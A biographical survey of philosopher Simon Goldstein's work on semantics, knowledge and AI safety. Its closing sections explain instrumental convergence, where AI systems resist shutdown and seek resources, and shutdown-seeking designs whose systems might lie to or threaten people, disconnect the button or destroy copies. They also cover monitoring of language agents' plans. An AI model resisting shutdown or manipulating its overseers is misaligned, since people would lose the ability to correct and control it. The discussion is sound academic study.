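# Simon Goldstein: a career from philosophy of language to AI safety

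## Rutgers and Lingnan: how sentences change information

Simon Goldstein is a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong who writes on language, knowledge and the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). He trained in formal semantics, which uses logic and mathematics to study what sentences mean, and has also worked in epistemology, the study of knowledge and rational belief. His more recent field, AI safety, is the study of how AI systems could do serious harm and how people might prevent it. Much of that work now concerns language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT.

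Goldstein's Lawfare contributor profile, *Simon Goldstein*, lists a BA from Yale and a PhD from Rutgers University in New Jersey. He finished the doctorate in 2017, and the alumni list of RuCCS, the Rutgers cognitive science centre, gives his first post as an assistant professorship at Lingnan University in Hong Kong. *Homogenous Alternative Semantics*, a conference paper he published with Fabrizio Cariani of Northwestern University in December 2017, already lists Lingnan as his affiliation. He then moved to the Dianoia Institute of Philosophy at the Australian Catholic University. His work on knowledge and on modals includes papers with Bob Beddor and Paolo Santorio. In 2023 he turned to AI and was a fellow of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. That November, Leiter Reports announced in *Goldstein from Dianoia/ACU to Hong Kong* that he would leave Dianoia, which was soon to close, for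 an associate professorship at the University of Hong Kong from January 2024.

### Meaning as a rule for changing a context

On the more familiar theory of meaning, to know what a sentence means is to know the conditions under which it is true. Its meaning can be pictured as a set of possible situations, and accepting the sentence as ruling out every situation outside that set. Dynamic semantics instead treats a sentence's meaning as a rule for changing the information of whoever accepts it. That information, called the context, is the set of possibilities still open at a given point in a conversation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Semantics* (2010), this view generalises the older theory and need not compete with it, since "rule out the situations where this is false" is one such rule.

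The two approaches treat words like "might" differently. Suppose two people in a windowless room have three possibilities open: it is raining, it is dry and cloudy, or it is dry and sunny. One of them says "It might be raining." Here "might" is an epistemic modal, a word for what the available information leaves open. Under the standard dynamic rule, the sentence leaves the context unchanged if it contains a rainy possibility, and otherwise removes every possibility. There is a rainy possibility, so nothing changes. Then somebody checks a phone and says "It is not raining," which removes the rainy possibility and leaves two. If anyone now repeats "It might be raining", the rule removes those two as well. The theory uses this empty context to represent a conversation that has contradicted itself.

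The order of sentences matters because the rule for "might" depends on the whole context. "It might be raining" followed by "It is not raining" leaves two possibilities, but the reverse order leaves none. If each sentence only removed a fixed set of situations from the context, both orders would give the same result.

Some philosophers of language accept the pattern but doubt that it calls for a new kind of meaning. They can say that a speaker who has just ruled out rain shouldn't then call it possible, and that a theory of sensible conversation will explain the clash without changing truth conditions. In his early work, Goldstein mostly assumed the dynamic view and disagreed with other dynamic semanticists about the details.

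Dynamic semantics had relied heavily on tests. A test is a dynamic meaning that either leaves the context as it was or reduces it to the empty set. The rule for "might" is a test, and semanticists had proposed tests for "must" and "if" as well. But nobody can learn anything from a test. Someone who hears "If the museum is shut, Ana is at the café" usually learns something. If the sentence is a test, the hearer either had that information already or ends up with no coherent information.

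In his dissertation, *Informative Dynamic Semantics*, Goldstein proposed new meanings for modals, conditionals and disjunctions (sentences with "or") that are not tests but are still dynamic in a strict sense. The rule for updating the hearer's information itself varies with what that information is, so it can't be replaced by a fixed set of possibilities.

### The driver, the butler and the gardener

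Conditionals gave Goldstein the most trouble. In *The Counterfactual Direct Argument* (2016), a talk he gave at Rutgers as a graduate student, he imagined a murder on an estate. He claimed that "If the driver hadn't done it, the butler or the gardener would have" implies "If the driver hadn't done it, then if the butler hadn't either, the gardener would have." This inference seems obvious, but combined with rules that most logicians accept, it leads to absurdity.

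One of those rules is modus ponens, which lets us infer B from "if A then B" and A. The published version, *The counterfactual direct argument* (Goldstein 2019), gives a very short proof of the clash, for which Goldstein thanks David Etlin. The proof starts with the trivial claim that if the butler or the gardener had done it, then the butler or the gardener would have done it. Applying the new inference to the second half gives "If the butler or the gardener had done it, then if the butler hadn't, the gardener would have." The proof then adds the premise that one of the two did in fact do it. By modus ponens, it follows that if the butler hadn't done it, the gardener would have.

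But that does not follow. The police may know that one of the two is guilty without having any reason to think that the other was ready to do it instead. Perhaps the butler did it and the gardener was the victim's closest friend. If the argument were good, "if A had happened, B would have" would follow just from the fact that A is false or B is true. Philosophers call a conditional that is true under just those conditions a material conditional, and hardly anyone thinks that counterfactuals work that way. If they did, two people who disagree about whether someone else would have shot Kennedy if Oswald hadn't would both be right, simply because Oswald did shoot him.

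Goldstein kept the inference and restricted modus ponens. Ordinary uses of the rule remain valid, since the proof only applies it to a conditional whose second half is itself a conditional. The philosopher Vann McGee had questioned the rule in such cases in 1985, for other reasons.

A small model shows how the rule can fail. Goldstein gives each context two sets of possibilities, those still open given what people know and a wider set for counterfactual thinking. Suppose the police know that the butler or the gardener did it, and the wider set also includes a possibility in which the cook did it. Removing the butler from the wider set leaves the gardener and the cook, so "If the butler hadn't done it, the gardener would have" fails. Evaluating the longer conditional starts with the supposition that it was the butler or the gardener, which removes the cook. Removing the butler then leaves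 only the gardener, so the longer conditional holds. Both premises are true in this context, but the conclusion is not.

Besides modus ponens, Goldstein has to give up the rule that A entails "A or B", because on his account "A or B" is acceptable only while both options are open and neither is certain. There is some independent support for giving up this rule. "Mary might be in New York or Los Angeles" seems to imply that she might be in New York and that she might be in Los Angeles. If "She is in New York" entailed "She is in New York or Los Angeles", then one could infer from "She might be in New York" that she might be in Los Angeles, or anywhere else.

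Goldstein also discusses an apparent counterexample at some length. Suppose the driver had a backup, either the butler or the gardener, and one of those two was the victim's mortal enemy and the other a devoted friend. The police don't know which was which. They can still say that if the driver hadn't done it, the butler or the gardener would have. But they should not add that if the butler hadn't done it either, the gardener would have, since the gardener may be the friend. Goldstein replies that the first sentence really has a different structure: either the butler would have done it or the gardener would have, and nobody knows which. The reply is fair, but he concedes that it has a major drawback, because ordinary logic lets one pass from that reading back to the original. He is more guarded in the 2019 paper than in the talk, listing other ways out of the puzzle and presenting his own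 as the best package for someone who wants to keep the inference.

The published theory is also a step back from the dissertation in one respect. Its counterfactual is still a test, and a footnote leaves counterfactuals that add information for another occasion.

### Conditional assertion

The dissertation's aim is clearer in his other 2019 paper on conditionals, which concerns the plain "if" of "If it's raining, the match is off." *A Theory of Conditional Assertion* (Goldstein 2019) takes up an idea that the American philosopher W. V. Quine described as the everyday attitude. Someone who says "if A, then B" asserts B on the condition that A. If A turns out false, it is as though the speaker had said nothing.

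Earlier versions of the idea had a bad reputation. Some implied that a conditional expresses nothing at all when its first half is false. William Lycan had objected with the case of a parent who tells a child that there will be no trip to the mall unless the lawn gets mowed. The child learns something at once, and can't make the parent's words meaningless by mowing the lawn. Goldstein's definition avoids this by talking about what happens to a context. A conditional counts as a conditional assertion if it meets two requirements:

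1. Accepting "if A, then B" and then learning A leaves one committed to B.
2. Accepting "if A, then B" and then learning that A is false leaves one exactly where learning that A is false would have left one anyway.

Under the second requirement, a conditional can be informative from the moment it is spoken, as long as that information makes no further difference once A turns out false. Lycan also questioned this requirement, because a politician who promises to sign a health-care bill if Congress passes one has told people something about future bills, even if this one fails. Goldstein replies that hearers can infer the politician's intentions from his willingness to speak, without those intentions being part of what the sentence means.

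No test can meet both requirements. Suppose a context contains two possibilities, one where it is dry and one where it is raining but the match is still on. Someone says "If it's raining, the match is off." A test must either leave the context alone or empty it. If it leaves the context alone, then learning that it is raining leaves the possibility where the match is on, which violates the first requirement. If it empties the context, then learning that it is dry leaves no possibilities. This violates the second requirement, because a hearer who had learned only that it was dry would still have the dry possibility.

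Goldstein replaces tests with what he calls "test-like" meanings. If adding A to the context would already establish B, the conditional "if A, B" changes nothing. Otherwise it keeps every possibility in which A is false, discards those in which A is true and B is false, and keeps some selection of those in which both are true. Keeping all of this last group gives the material conditional. Keeping none is too strong, because anyone told that there will be no match if it rains would have to conclude that it isn't raining. Goldstein wants something in between but doesn't settle on a rule, so the paper offers a family of meanings rather than a single one.

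Anyone who accepts the definition must also accept a disputed inference from "The butler did it" to "If the butler didn't do it, the gardener did", which sounds terrible. The material conditional has the same defect, but Goldstein's account avoids another of its problems. Sally bets that a coin will come up heads on both of two tosses, and it does. "If at least one toss came up heads, Sally won" still sounds false, although both halves are true. Unlike the material conditional, Goldstein's definition doesn't force anyone to accept that sentence.

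Lingnan's record of *A Theory of Conditional Assertion* links the paper to a grant from Hong Kong's Research Grants Council for a project called "New Work in Dynamic Semantics". The project ran from 1 January to 30 September 2019, and the university lists it as curtailed. The same grant supported the counterfactual paper.

### Two principles that do not fit together

Goldstein's work with Cariani from the Lingnan years is more about what any theory of "if" can achieve than about dynamic meaning. *Conditional Heresies* (Cariani and Goldstein 2018) examines two attractive principles that David Lewis's logic of counterfactuals rejects.

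The first principle is simplification of disjunctive antecedents. If we would have solved the puzzle had Hiro or Ezra come, then we would have solved it had Hiro come, and we would have solved it had Ezra come. Almost everyone readily accepts this inference. The second is conditional excluded middle, which says that for any A and B, either B would be true if A were true, or B would be false if A were true. The evidence for it is less direct. "No student will succeed if he goofs off" seems to mean the same as "Every student will fail if he goofs off", and the principle explains why.

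Cariani and Goldstein show the clash with an example about three people. By excluded middle, either "if Abe flies or Bea runs, Cleo swims" or "if Abe flies or Bea runs, Cleo doesn't swim" is true. By simplification, Cleo then either swims if Abe flies and also if Bea runs, or doesn't swim in either case. But Cleo could easily be someone who swims if Abe flies and doesn't if Bea runs. The two principles together rule this out, provided that "if Bea runs, Cleo swims" and "if Bea runs, Cleo doesn't swim" can't both be true. With a few more standard assumptions, including modus ponens, the principles make every conditional equivalent to the material conditional.

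One could give up simplification, since there are known cases against it. For example, someone might say that if Spain had joined the Allies or the Nazis in the Second World War, it would have joined the Nazis. Nobody infers from this that if Spain had joined the Allies, it would have joined the Nazis. Cariani and Goldstein treat such cases as local exceptions and try to keep both principles.

Their repair draws on the grammar of plurals. "The cherries in my yard are ripe" means that all of them are, and "The cherries in my yard are not ripe" means that none are. When half are ripe, neither sentence seems right, because both presuppose that the cherries are alike. They propose that "If Abe flies or Bea runs, Cleo swims" likewise presupposes that the two cases turn out alike. In the story about Cleo they don't, so the sentence is neither true nor false. Excluded middle still holds, because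 it only has to be true when the sentences in it have truth values.

The drawback is that entailment stops being transitive. A can entail B, and B can entail C, without A entailing C. Each step of the argument about Cleo is valid on their definition, which requires only that the conclusion be true whenever the premises are true and the conclusion's presuppositions hold. Yet the steps lead from a logical truth to a claim that can be false. Michael Dummett had complained that giving up transitivity threatens the whole idea of proof, and this worry seems forceful, since a long proof is a series of short steps. Cariani and Goldstein answer that the failures are highly localised. For readers who still object, they suggest keeping ordinary entailment and using their looser relation to describe which inferences are reasonable in conversation. Robert Stalnaker introduced this notion of reasonable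 inference in 1975, and it isn't transitive either.

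## The Dianoia Institute: what it takes to know that you know

The Dianoia Institute of Philosophy was a research institute that the Australian Catholic University (ACU) created in 2019. ACU recruited philosophers from around the world. The institute's director, Stephen Finlay, told the student newspaper Honi Soit that many had left jobs with lifetime tenure because the university promised them permanent, research-only posts. Goldstein joined in the institute's first year.

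In September 2023 the university proposed closing the institute. In a statement that month, ACU (2023) forecast a deficit of more than $30 million and said its staffing in philosophy, history and related subjects was out of proportion to its student numbers. The final decision came on 12 October. ACU's *Academic Final Change Management Plan* (2023) praised Dianoia's staff as world-class but said their research did not inform what the university's School of Philosophy taught. The institute had the equivalent of 14 full-time continuing academics, compared with 6.4 in the School.

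The institute's members disputed the financial case, arguing in Leiter Reports' *Statement by Dianoia Institute of Philosophy on Proposed ACU Change Plan* (2023) that ACU's spending on academic staff had stayed flat since 2017 and that deficits began only in 2022, after a change of administration. If so, spending on academics didn't cause the deficit, but ACU could still have had more philosophers than its teaching needed. The university kept a post for Finlay and let the others compete for five new jobs that included teaching. According to Daily Nous' *ACU Finalizes Plan to Close Dianoia Institute of Philosophy* (2023), nine philosophers would be out of work. Goldstein left for Hong Kong.

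### Knowing what might be the case

Goldstein did most of his work on knowledge at Dianoia, and some of it grew out of his earlier work on "might". In dynamic semantics, "It might be raining" doesn't rule out a fixed set of situations. But people say they know it might be raining, and philosophers usually take knowledge to be a relation to something that is true or false of the world. In *Mighty Knowledge* (2021), Beddor and Goldstein ask what such a person knows.

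A simple answer is that knowing it might be raining is just not knowing that it isn't. Beddor and Goldstein call this the transparency theory and argue that it makes this kind of knowledge far too easy to get. Suppose Joey has failed an exam but hasn't seen the results, and thinks he might have passed. Nothing he knows rules out a pass, so according to the theory he knows that he might have passed. The examiners, who have seen his mark, wouldn't agree that he knows this. More generally, nobody can know something false, so if it is raining, nobody knows that it isn't. The theory then implies that everyone knows it might be raining, including people who are convinced that it is dry.

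Beddor and Goldstein instead use a principle called safety, under which a belief counts as knowledge only if the believer couldn't easily have held it falsely. Someone who looks at a stopped clock at exactly three o'clock has a true belief about the time, but would have formed a false belief by looking a minute earlier. The philosopher Sarah Moss had already applied this idea to "might" and "probably". In one of her cases, psychologists send people letters about whether they probably find a friend attractive. Disgruntled assistants have sent nearly everyone a fake letter saying yes, but Alice gets a genuine one, which also says yes. She is right that she probably finds her friend Bert attractive, but she doesn't seem to know it, since she could easily have been misled.

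The meaning of "misled" is less clear here if "probably" sentences aren't true or false of a situation in the ordinary way. Beddor and Goldstein propose that each possible situation determines its own body of information, which they call worldly information. For Alice to know that she probably finds Bert attractive, the worldly probability must be high in every nearby situation where she is confident that she does. It is low in some situations where she gets a fake letter, so she doesn't know. They offer two candidates for worldly information, objective chance and a kind of evidential probability. Much of the proposal's success depends on whether either can play this role in every case.

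According to the abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, Goldstein and Paolo Santorio's *Probability for Epistemic Modalities* (2021) defends the principle that the probability of "if A, then C" is the probability of C after learning A, despite well-known proofs that seem to rule it out.

### The KK principle and the tree

Safety also bears on the older question of whether people who know something always know that they know it. The claim that they do is called the KK principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle*, the principle appeals naturally to internalists, who roughly think that whatever turns a belief into knowledge must be accessible to the believer. Externalists tend to reject it.

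The best-known argument against KK comes from the British philosopher Timothy Williamson and concerns inexact knowledge. Suppose you are looking at a tree that seems about 20 metres tall, and you can judge heights only to within a metre. For simplicity, count only whole metres. If the tree were 6 metres tall, you couldn't know that it wasn't 5, because you can't tell the two heights apart by sight. The same goes for every other height. This is a margin-for-error principle: if you know that the tree is not a given number of metres tall, it is not one metre taller than that either.

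You know that the tree isn't 5 metres tall. By KK, you know that you know this. If you also know the margin-for-error principle, you can deduce that the tree isn't 6 metres tall, and so you know that too. Repeating this reasoning lets you rule out 7 metres, then 8, and eventually 20 and every other height. But the tree has some height, and nobody can know that it isn't that height. So at least one of the argument's assumptions must be false, and Williamson and many others reject KK.

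Other counterexamples are more ordinary. In one, Jean studied English history at school but has forgotten taking the course. She thinks she knows nothing about the subject, but if forced to guess when Queen Elizabeth I died, she reliably gets it right. Plausibly, she knows the date without knowing that she knows it. A dog can also know that there is food in its bowl without having any concept of knowledge.

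### Fragile knowledge

Rejecting KK makes it harder to explain why "It's raining, but I don't know whether I know that it's raining" sounds terrible. On a popular view, people should assert only what they know. If KK is true, nobody could know that this sentence is true, so nobody should assert it. If KK is false, it seems that someone could know it, and it is harder to see why they shouldn't say it. Defenders of KK had used such sentences, which philosophers call dubious assertions, as evidence for the principle.

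In *Fragile Knowledge* (2022), Goldstein argues that a weaker principle, which he calls Fragility, is enough to explain the oddity. It holds that if you know that you don't know that you know something, then you don't know it. Anyone who knew the sentence about the rain would have to know that it is raining and also know that they don't know that they know this. Fragility implies that no one can know both.

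Jean can still know when Elizabeth died without knowing that she knows. But if she learns this, she either loses her knowledge of the date or comes to know that she has it. Until then, Fragility leaves her with no proper answer if she states the date and somebody asks whether she knows it, since even "I don't know" would report something that she doesn't know. Daniel Greco, who defends KK, finds it implausible that the norms of conversation allow a speaker to be left without a proper answer, but Goldstein is willing to accept this.

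To show that Fragility can coexist with limited powers of perception, Goldstein adapts a model of Williamson's. Suppose the temperature appears to be 75 degrees Fahrenheit and the minimum margin for error is 5 degrees. In Williamson's model, your margin grows as the appearance becomes less accurate:

| Actual temperature | What you know in Williamson's model | What you know in Goldstein's version |
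|---|---|---|
| 75 | between 70 and 80 | between 70 and 80 |
| 77 | between 68 and 82 | between 70 and 80 |
| 80 | between 65 and 85 | between 70 and 80 |
| 83 | between 62 and 88 | between 62 and 88 |

Fragility fails in Williamson's model when the temperature is 77. You know that it is between 68 and 82. But even if the appearance were accurate, the narrowest range you could know that you know would be 65 to 85. You can work this out, so you know that you don't know that you know the temperature is between 68 and 82. In Goldstein's version, what you know stays the same as long as the appearance is within 5 degrees of the truth, and in those cases you always know that you know it. At 83 degrees KK fails, but for all you know the temperature is 75, where KK holds.

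The view has a drawback at the edge of the zone. When the temperature is exactly 80, you know that it is no higher than 80, with no room for error. Williamson rejects such "cliff-edge" knowledge because the temperature could easily have been slightly higher while looking the same. Goldstein accepts this drawback.

### Why omega knowledge matters

Omega knowledge is knowing something, knowing that one knows it, and so on without end. In *Iterated Knowledge* (Oxford University Press, 2024), Goldstein argues that people need omega knowledge before they may assert something, act on it, stop inquiring into it or be certain of it.

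One argument is that "It's raining, but I don't know that I know that I know that it's raining" also sounds wrong, and still seems to even with more levels. A rule that people should assert only what they know that they know wouldn't explain this, but a rule requiring omega knowledge would.

The other argument is about norms in general. You may drive home from a bar only if you are sober. But if you have had two beers and don't know whether you are sober, you shouldn't drive, even if you are. Goldstein generalises this into a rule he calls Norm Iteration: if you may do something only when a condition holds, you may do it only when you know that the condition holds. Knowing that you are sober then becomes a condition on driving, so the rule applies again, and you must know that you know. This repeats without end, so you need omega knowledge.

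The companion paper *Omega Knowledge Matters* adds cases where ordinary knowledge doesn't seem to be enough. Hugo, an expert on Roman history, gets a jellybean for each right answer and a painful shock for each wrong one. He knows that Caesar was born in 100 BC, but it is reasonable for him to stay silent. Mia knows from her experiments that a drug makes mice hyperactive, but it would still be irrational for her to ignore the largest study yet on the question when a colleague emails it to her. Goldstein suggests that both lack omega knowledge, which he equates with being entitled to certainty. But Beddor, who came up with Mia's case, explains such examples by treating certainty as a basic notion, without appealing to levels of knowledge. The cases therefore support requiring something more than knowledge, but they don't show that it is omega knowledge.

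A sceptic can accept all this and still object that nobody has any omega knowledge. In Williamson's temperature model, if the appearance is accurate, you know that the temperature is between 70 and 80. The narrowest range you know that you know is 65 to 85, and at the next level it is 60 to 90. Each level widens the range by 5 degrees at both ends, so for any limit you put on the temperature, there is some level at which you no longer know that it holds. If omega knowledge is necessary for assertion, you should never say anything about the temperature, or about most other things.

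Goldstein turns this argument around. People properly make ordinary claims and act on them all the time, so omega knowledge must be common, and the theories that make it so scarce must be wrong. He offers three replacements:

- **Reflective Luminosity:** if you know that you know something, you omega know it. Jean and the dog have only the first level, but anyone who reaches the second gets all the rest.
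- **Fragility**, in a stronger form than in the 2022 paper: if you know something, then for all you know, you omega know it.
- **Variable Margins:** there is always some margin for error, but its size can vary. If it shrinks quickly enough, the extra levels stop costing you anything.

Each theory has a drawback. Reflective Luminosity, for example, requires exceptions to the original margin-for-error principle, because otherwise a version of the tree argument would show that nobody knows that they know anything about the tree's height. Goldstein says that the principle is normally true. He leans towards either Reflective Luminosity or Fragility but doesn't choose between them.

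Someone who thinks omega knowledge is rare could also deny that Norm Iteration applies at every level. Driving when you don't know that you are sober is bad, driving when you don't know that you know is less bad, and after enough levels perhaps nothing is wrong at all. Goldstein answers that dubious assertions should then sound less odd as the levels increase, and he doesn't think they do. Matthew Benton has warned that the longer ones may be too hard to follow. Goldstein replies that an equally complicated sentence about two people can sound fine, such as one saying that it's raining but that Mary is unsure whether John knows whether she knows it. That comparison is a good test for two or three levels but much weaker evidence about the hundredth.

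### Objections from both directions

In *Abominable KK Failures*, Kevin Dorst defends KK by arguing that if it fails, people could know and properly assert another kind of strange sentence, such as "Even if I don't know that Padua is in Italy, Padua is in Italy." Goldstein replies in a footnote to the book that an omega-knowledge rule for assertion also forbids these sentences. To assert one, you would have to omega know that, for all you know, you don't know that Padua is in Italy. But you can deduce that Padua is in Italy from the sentence and the trivial fact that whatever you know is true. You would then omega know that Padua is in Italy, which contradicts the requirement.

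Bernhard Salow of Oxford has a more damaging objection, because it targets the idea that omega knowledge is worth having. In *Iterated Knowledge Isn't Better Knowledge*, he imagines that you count 350 people in a lecture room, with a margin for error of 5. The count happens to be exactly right. You know that there are at most 355 people, but you don't know that you know it. You then ask a completely trustworthy oracle whether you miscounted by between 1 and 5, and it says no. Together with what you already knew, this leaves 350 as the only possible number. The answer removes the intermediate possibilities that had blocked higher levels of knowledge, so on Reflective Luminosity or Variable Margins you now omega know that there are at most 355 people.

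But the oracle's answer gave you no evidence for that limit, since it would have said the same thing if there had been more than 355 people. Suppose you are the fire-safety officer and the legal limit is 355. If you should have recounted before asking the oracle, you should still recount afterwards. So gaining omega knowledge hasn't made the claim any better to act on or assert. Salow also gives a version for Fragility, in which the count is off by 6.

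One might reply that the oracle's answer undermines your original knowledge, because it eliminates possibilities close to 350 but none further away. Salow anticipates this with a case in which the oracle instead rules out any overcount, as well as any undercount of 7 or fewer. Your count is then more likely to be within 5 of the true number than it was before (about 94%, up from 92%), and the puzzle remains. This seems to be a serious problem for Goldstein. He could still say that omega knowledge is necessary for proper action, but he would have to give up his suggestion that it is sufficient.

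Salow thinks that the case helps KK, on which anyone who knows something also has omega knowledge of it. Goldstein and the philosopher John Hawthorne, later his co-author on existential risk, argue against KK in *KK is Wrong Because We Say So* (2024). In their example, Doubting Dudley says that he knows he has hands but doesn't have a hundred levels of knowledge that he does. He says only what he believes, and he never believes anything he knows to be false. If KK were true, knowing that he has hands would give him all hundred levels, and he would know that he had them. He would then believe something he knew to be false. A defender of KK has to deny either that Dudley knows he has hands or that he is as sincere and consistent as described.

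### Safety against closure

The arguments about the tree and the lecture room both rely on closure, the principle that if you know some premises and competently deduce a conclusion from them, you know the conclusion. Goldstein assumes closure throughout *Iterated Knowledge*, but it is hard to combine with safety.

Suppose Ana sees Ben in the library and deduces that someone is in the library. Her belief about Ben is safe, because she could not easily have been wrong about it. But Ben nearly stayed at home, and if he had, she would have believed a false rumour that Carl was there and drawn the same conclusion from that. Her belief that someone is in the library could therefore easily have been false. If knowledge requires safety, she doesn't know that someone is there, but by closure she does, because she deduced it from something she knows.

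Williamson's solution is to count how she learned the premise as part of her method for reaching the conclusion. Relying on a rumour is then a different method, so what would have happened with the rumour no longer matters. In *Safety, Closure, and Extended Methods* (2024; abstract on PhilPeople), Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that this solution is untenable because it makes some things too easy to know. A problem of this kind might arise if Ana's method includes seeing Ben. She has then seen him in every situation where she uses that method, so if she uses it to form the belief that she saw him and didn't merely hear a rumour, that belief could never be false, however bad she is at telling the difference.

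## The Center for AI Safety fellowship: shutdown, language agents and wellbeing

The Center for AI Safety set up its Philosophy Fellowship because AI safety was a young field and nobody had yet done much of its conceptual groundwork. *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) offered philosophy PhD students and postdoctoral researchers a $60,000 grant and a housing stipend to work on the field's conceptual problems from January to August 2023. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,433,000 for the fellowship, a workshop and some competition prizes.

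Goldstein was already an associate professor at Dianoia when he took part. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini of Rutgers University–Newark, another fellow, became a regular co-author. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* page also lists work by Elliott Thornley, J. Dmitri Gallow and Nathaniel Sharadin, among others, and gives the fellows' total output as eighteen papers. Goldstein's profile on the Center's website lists his interest as the ethics and safety of language agents, but doesn't include his reasons for turning to AI. Between May and August 2023 he wrote or co-wrote drafts on shutdown, conflict between AI systems, and deception, and published a journal article on language agents.

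### Shutdown as a goal

An AI system with almost any goal seems to have a reason to stop people from switching it off. A system built to make paperclips, for example, will make fewer if it is switched off. It also has a reason to acquire money and computing power, which help with nearly any goal. Researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence, and it is a large part of why they worry about AI systems with apparently harmless goals.

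In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose reversing the incentive to avoid shutdown by building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. A system that could reach this goal immediately would be useless, so its designers make shutdown harder to reach. If they are worried about hacking, for example, they can lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code and promise to open the safe once the system has done some useful work. The system then has to do the work unless it learns to hack. If it does learn, it opens the safe and turns itself off, so the goal works as a tripwire for the dangerous ability.

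Goldstein and Robinson claim two other benefits. One is that shutdown is a fairly easy goal to define for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for what it does. Rewards often fail to capture what the designer wants. In one experiment, researchers wanted a system to stack one Lego brick on another and rewarded it for the height of the brick's bottom face. The system learned to flip the brick over instead. Human flourishing would be far harder to capture in a reward than a stack of bricks, but shutdown could be defined, for example, as computing use below some threshold. Trainers could also reward the system each time it presses an off button.

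The other benefit is that the system has less reason to go to extremes. A system that has to make at least a thousand paperclips can never be quite certain that it has succeeded, so it may keep making and counting them until it competes with people for resources. A system that has shut down can't keep working or checking its results. It also can't wrongly believe that it has ceased to exist, since it would have to exist to believe anything.

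Goldstein and Robinson themselves raise two ways that training could still go wrong. The system might come to value pressing the button instead of shutting down, and then disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it. It might also count every copy of itself as part of itself and try to destroy the world to make sure no copy survived.

The best-known objection comes from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. If the system can't reach the shutdown button, it may try to lie to people or frighten them into pressing it. Such a system could be dangerous, or people might shut it down so often that it was useless.

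Goldstein and Robinson see this as a problem of designing the system's surroundings. Suppose a system that should draw cute animals starts producing disturbing pictures so that somebody will turn it off. Its operators have lost little. They turn it off and change the next version so that it gains less by misbehaving than by working. For example, they could respond to bad behaviour with a "slow shutdown", which cuts the system's computing power until it is barely running and can do nothing to speed up its shutdown.

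Trying again with a new version is a good answer to a system that uses disturbing pictures to get itself shut down. It is a weaker answer to a system that can make a serious threat, because it assumes that the first failure did little damage. People could always give in, since the system is only asking them to turn it off. But if they reliably did so, the system could get shut down faster by making threats than by doing its work. The slow shutdown would remove that incentive only if people could impose it on a system that was already threatening them.

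Goldstein and Robinson also consider using shutdown-seeking systems only during development, to check that the training process is safe, and then giving the deployed systems ordinary goals. That would avoid the loss of usefulness, but they admit that the deployed systems would no longer have the tripwire.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), takes up the proposal and gives the system a second goal. Its primary goal is to shut down, and if it can't, it should do its ordinary job as well as possible. Developers could then add the shutdown goal to whatever other safety methods they use. Conitzer sets out four conditions which together would ensure that nobody ever builds a dangerously capable system:

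1. Every dangerous ability has a weaker version that is already enough for the system to shut itself down.
2. Developers test a system at that weaker level before they build a dangerous one.
3. That system does shut itself down immediately.
4. People then stop building stronger systems.

Conitzer calls these assumptions rather strong. The fourth is awkward for Goldstein and Robinson because their answer to the manipulation objection relies on trying again. Conitzer thinks another attempt might make sense after careful study, but that the failsafe is pointless if developers just make shutdown harder each time. He also worries that people might depend on a system for years before it worked out how to turn itself off.

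The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), questions how much the problem adds to the case for existential risk. An AI system may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and a catastrophe would defeat many of them. So even if staying on is useful to a system, it wouldn't necessarily resist a request to shut down when disaster was likely. Thorstad also argues that some technical solutions reduce performance too much. His worked example is a different method from shutdown-seeking AI, one that trains agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, so it doesn't directly count against shutdown-seeking AI. A shutdown-seeking system would more likely lose performance by spending time looking for a way to shut down, and Conitzer thinks designers could keep that time short.

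### Language agents and the risk of catastrophe

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that a safer kind of AI, the language agent, had already arrived. A language agent uses a language model to reason and plan, and stores its goals, plans and observations as text. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that researchers at Stanford and Google filled with language agents in 2023. Each agent started with a short description of its job, relationships and goals. It recorded its observations in English, and the language model picked out the important memories, drew general conclusions from them and wrote a plan for the next day. One agent's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent met and invited every resident, and asked what they would like to do there.

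In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this design eases three safety problems. The first, which the Lego experiment illustrates, is a reward that fails to capture the designer's aim. A language agent doesn't need a reward for stacking bricks. Its user can write "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and the language model can interpret the instruction with enough common sense to rule out flipping a brick over.

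Even with the right reward, a system can learn the wrong goal. Researchers trained one system to open chests with keys in a setting where keys were scarce. When they moved it to one with plenty of keys and few chests, it collected keys for their own sake. Another system learned to find a yellow diagonal line, but its training didn't settle whether the colour or the shape mattered. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that a language agent would understand that spare keys are useless, and that its user could tell it whether to look for yellow things or diagonal lines.

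The third problem is that it is hard to tell why a neural network does what it does. People can read a language agent's goals and plans in its files, and other AI systems could check them for signs of danger. The language model that writes the plans is still opaque, but so are the neurons behind a human's plans.

To show what this might mean for the overall risk, they start from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate that humanity has about a 10% chance of suffering a catastrophe through loss of control, if AGI arrives. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as humans at most economically valuable work. Carlsmith multiplies four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini lower three of them, in a bolder and a more cautious version:

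| Step | Carlsmith | Bolder cut | More cautious cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that doesn't seek power is much harder to build than AGI that may | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

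The sizes of the cuts are illustrative, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say they find precise probabilities hard to assign. The bigger difficulty is that the lower rows apply only if things have already gone wrong. By the third row, safe AGI has proved hard to build and some systems are seeking power, so it is much less clear that people could still rely on the agents' readable plans to cut the remaining risk by nine tenths.

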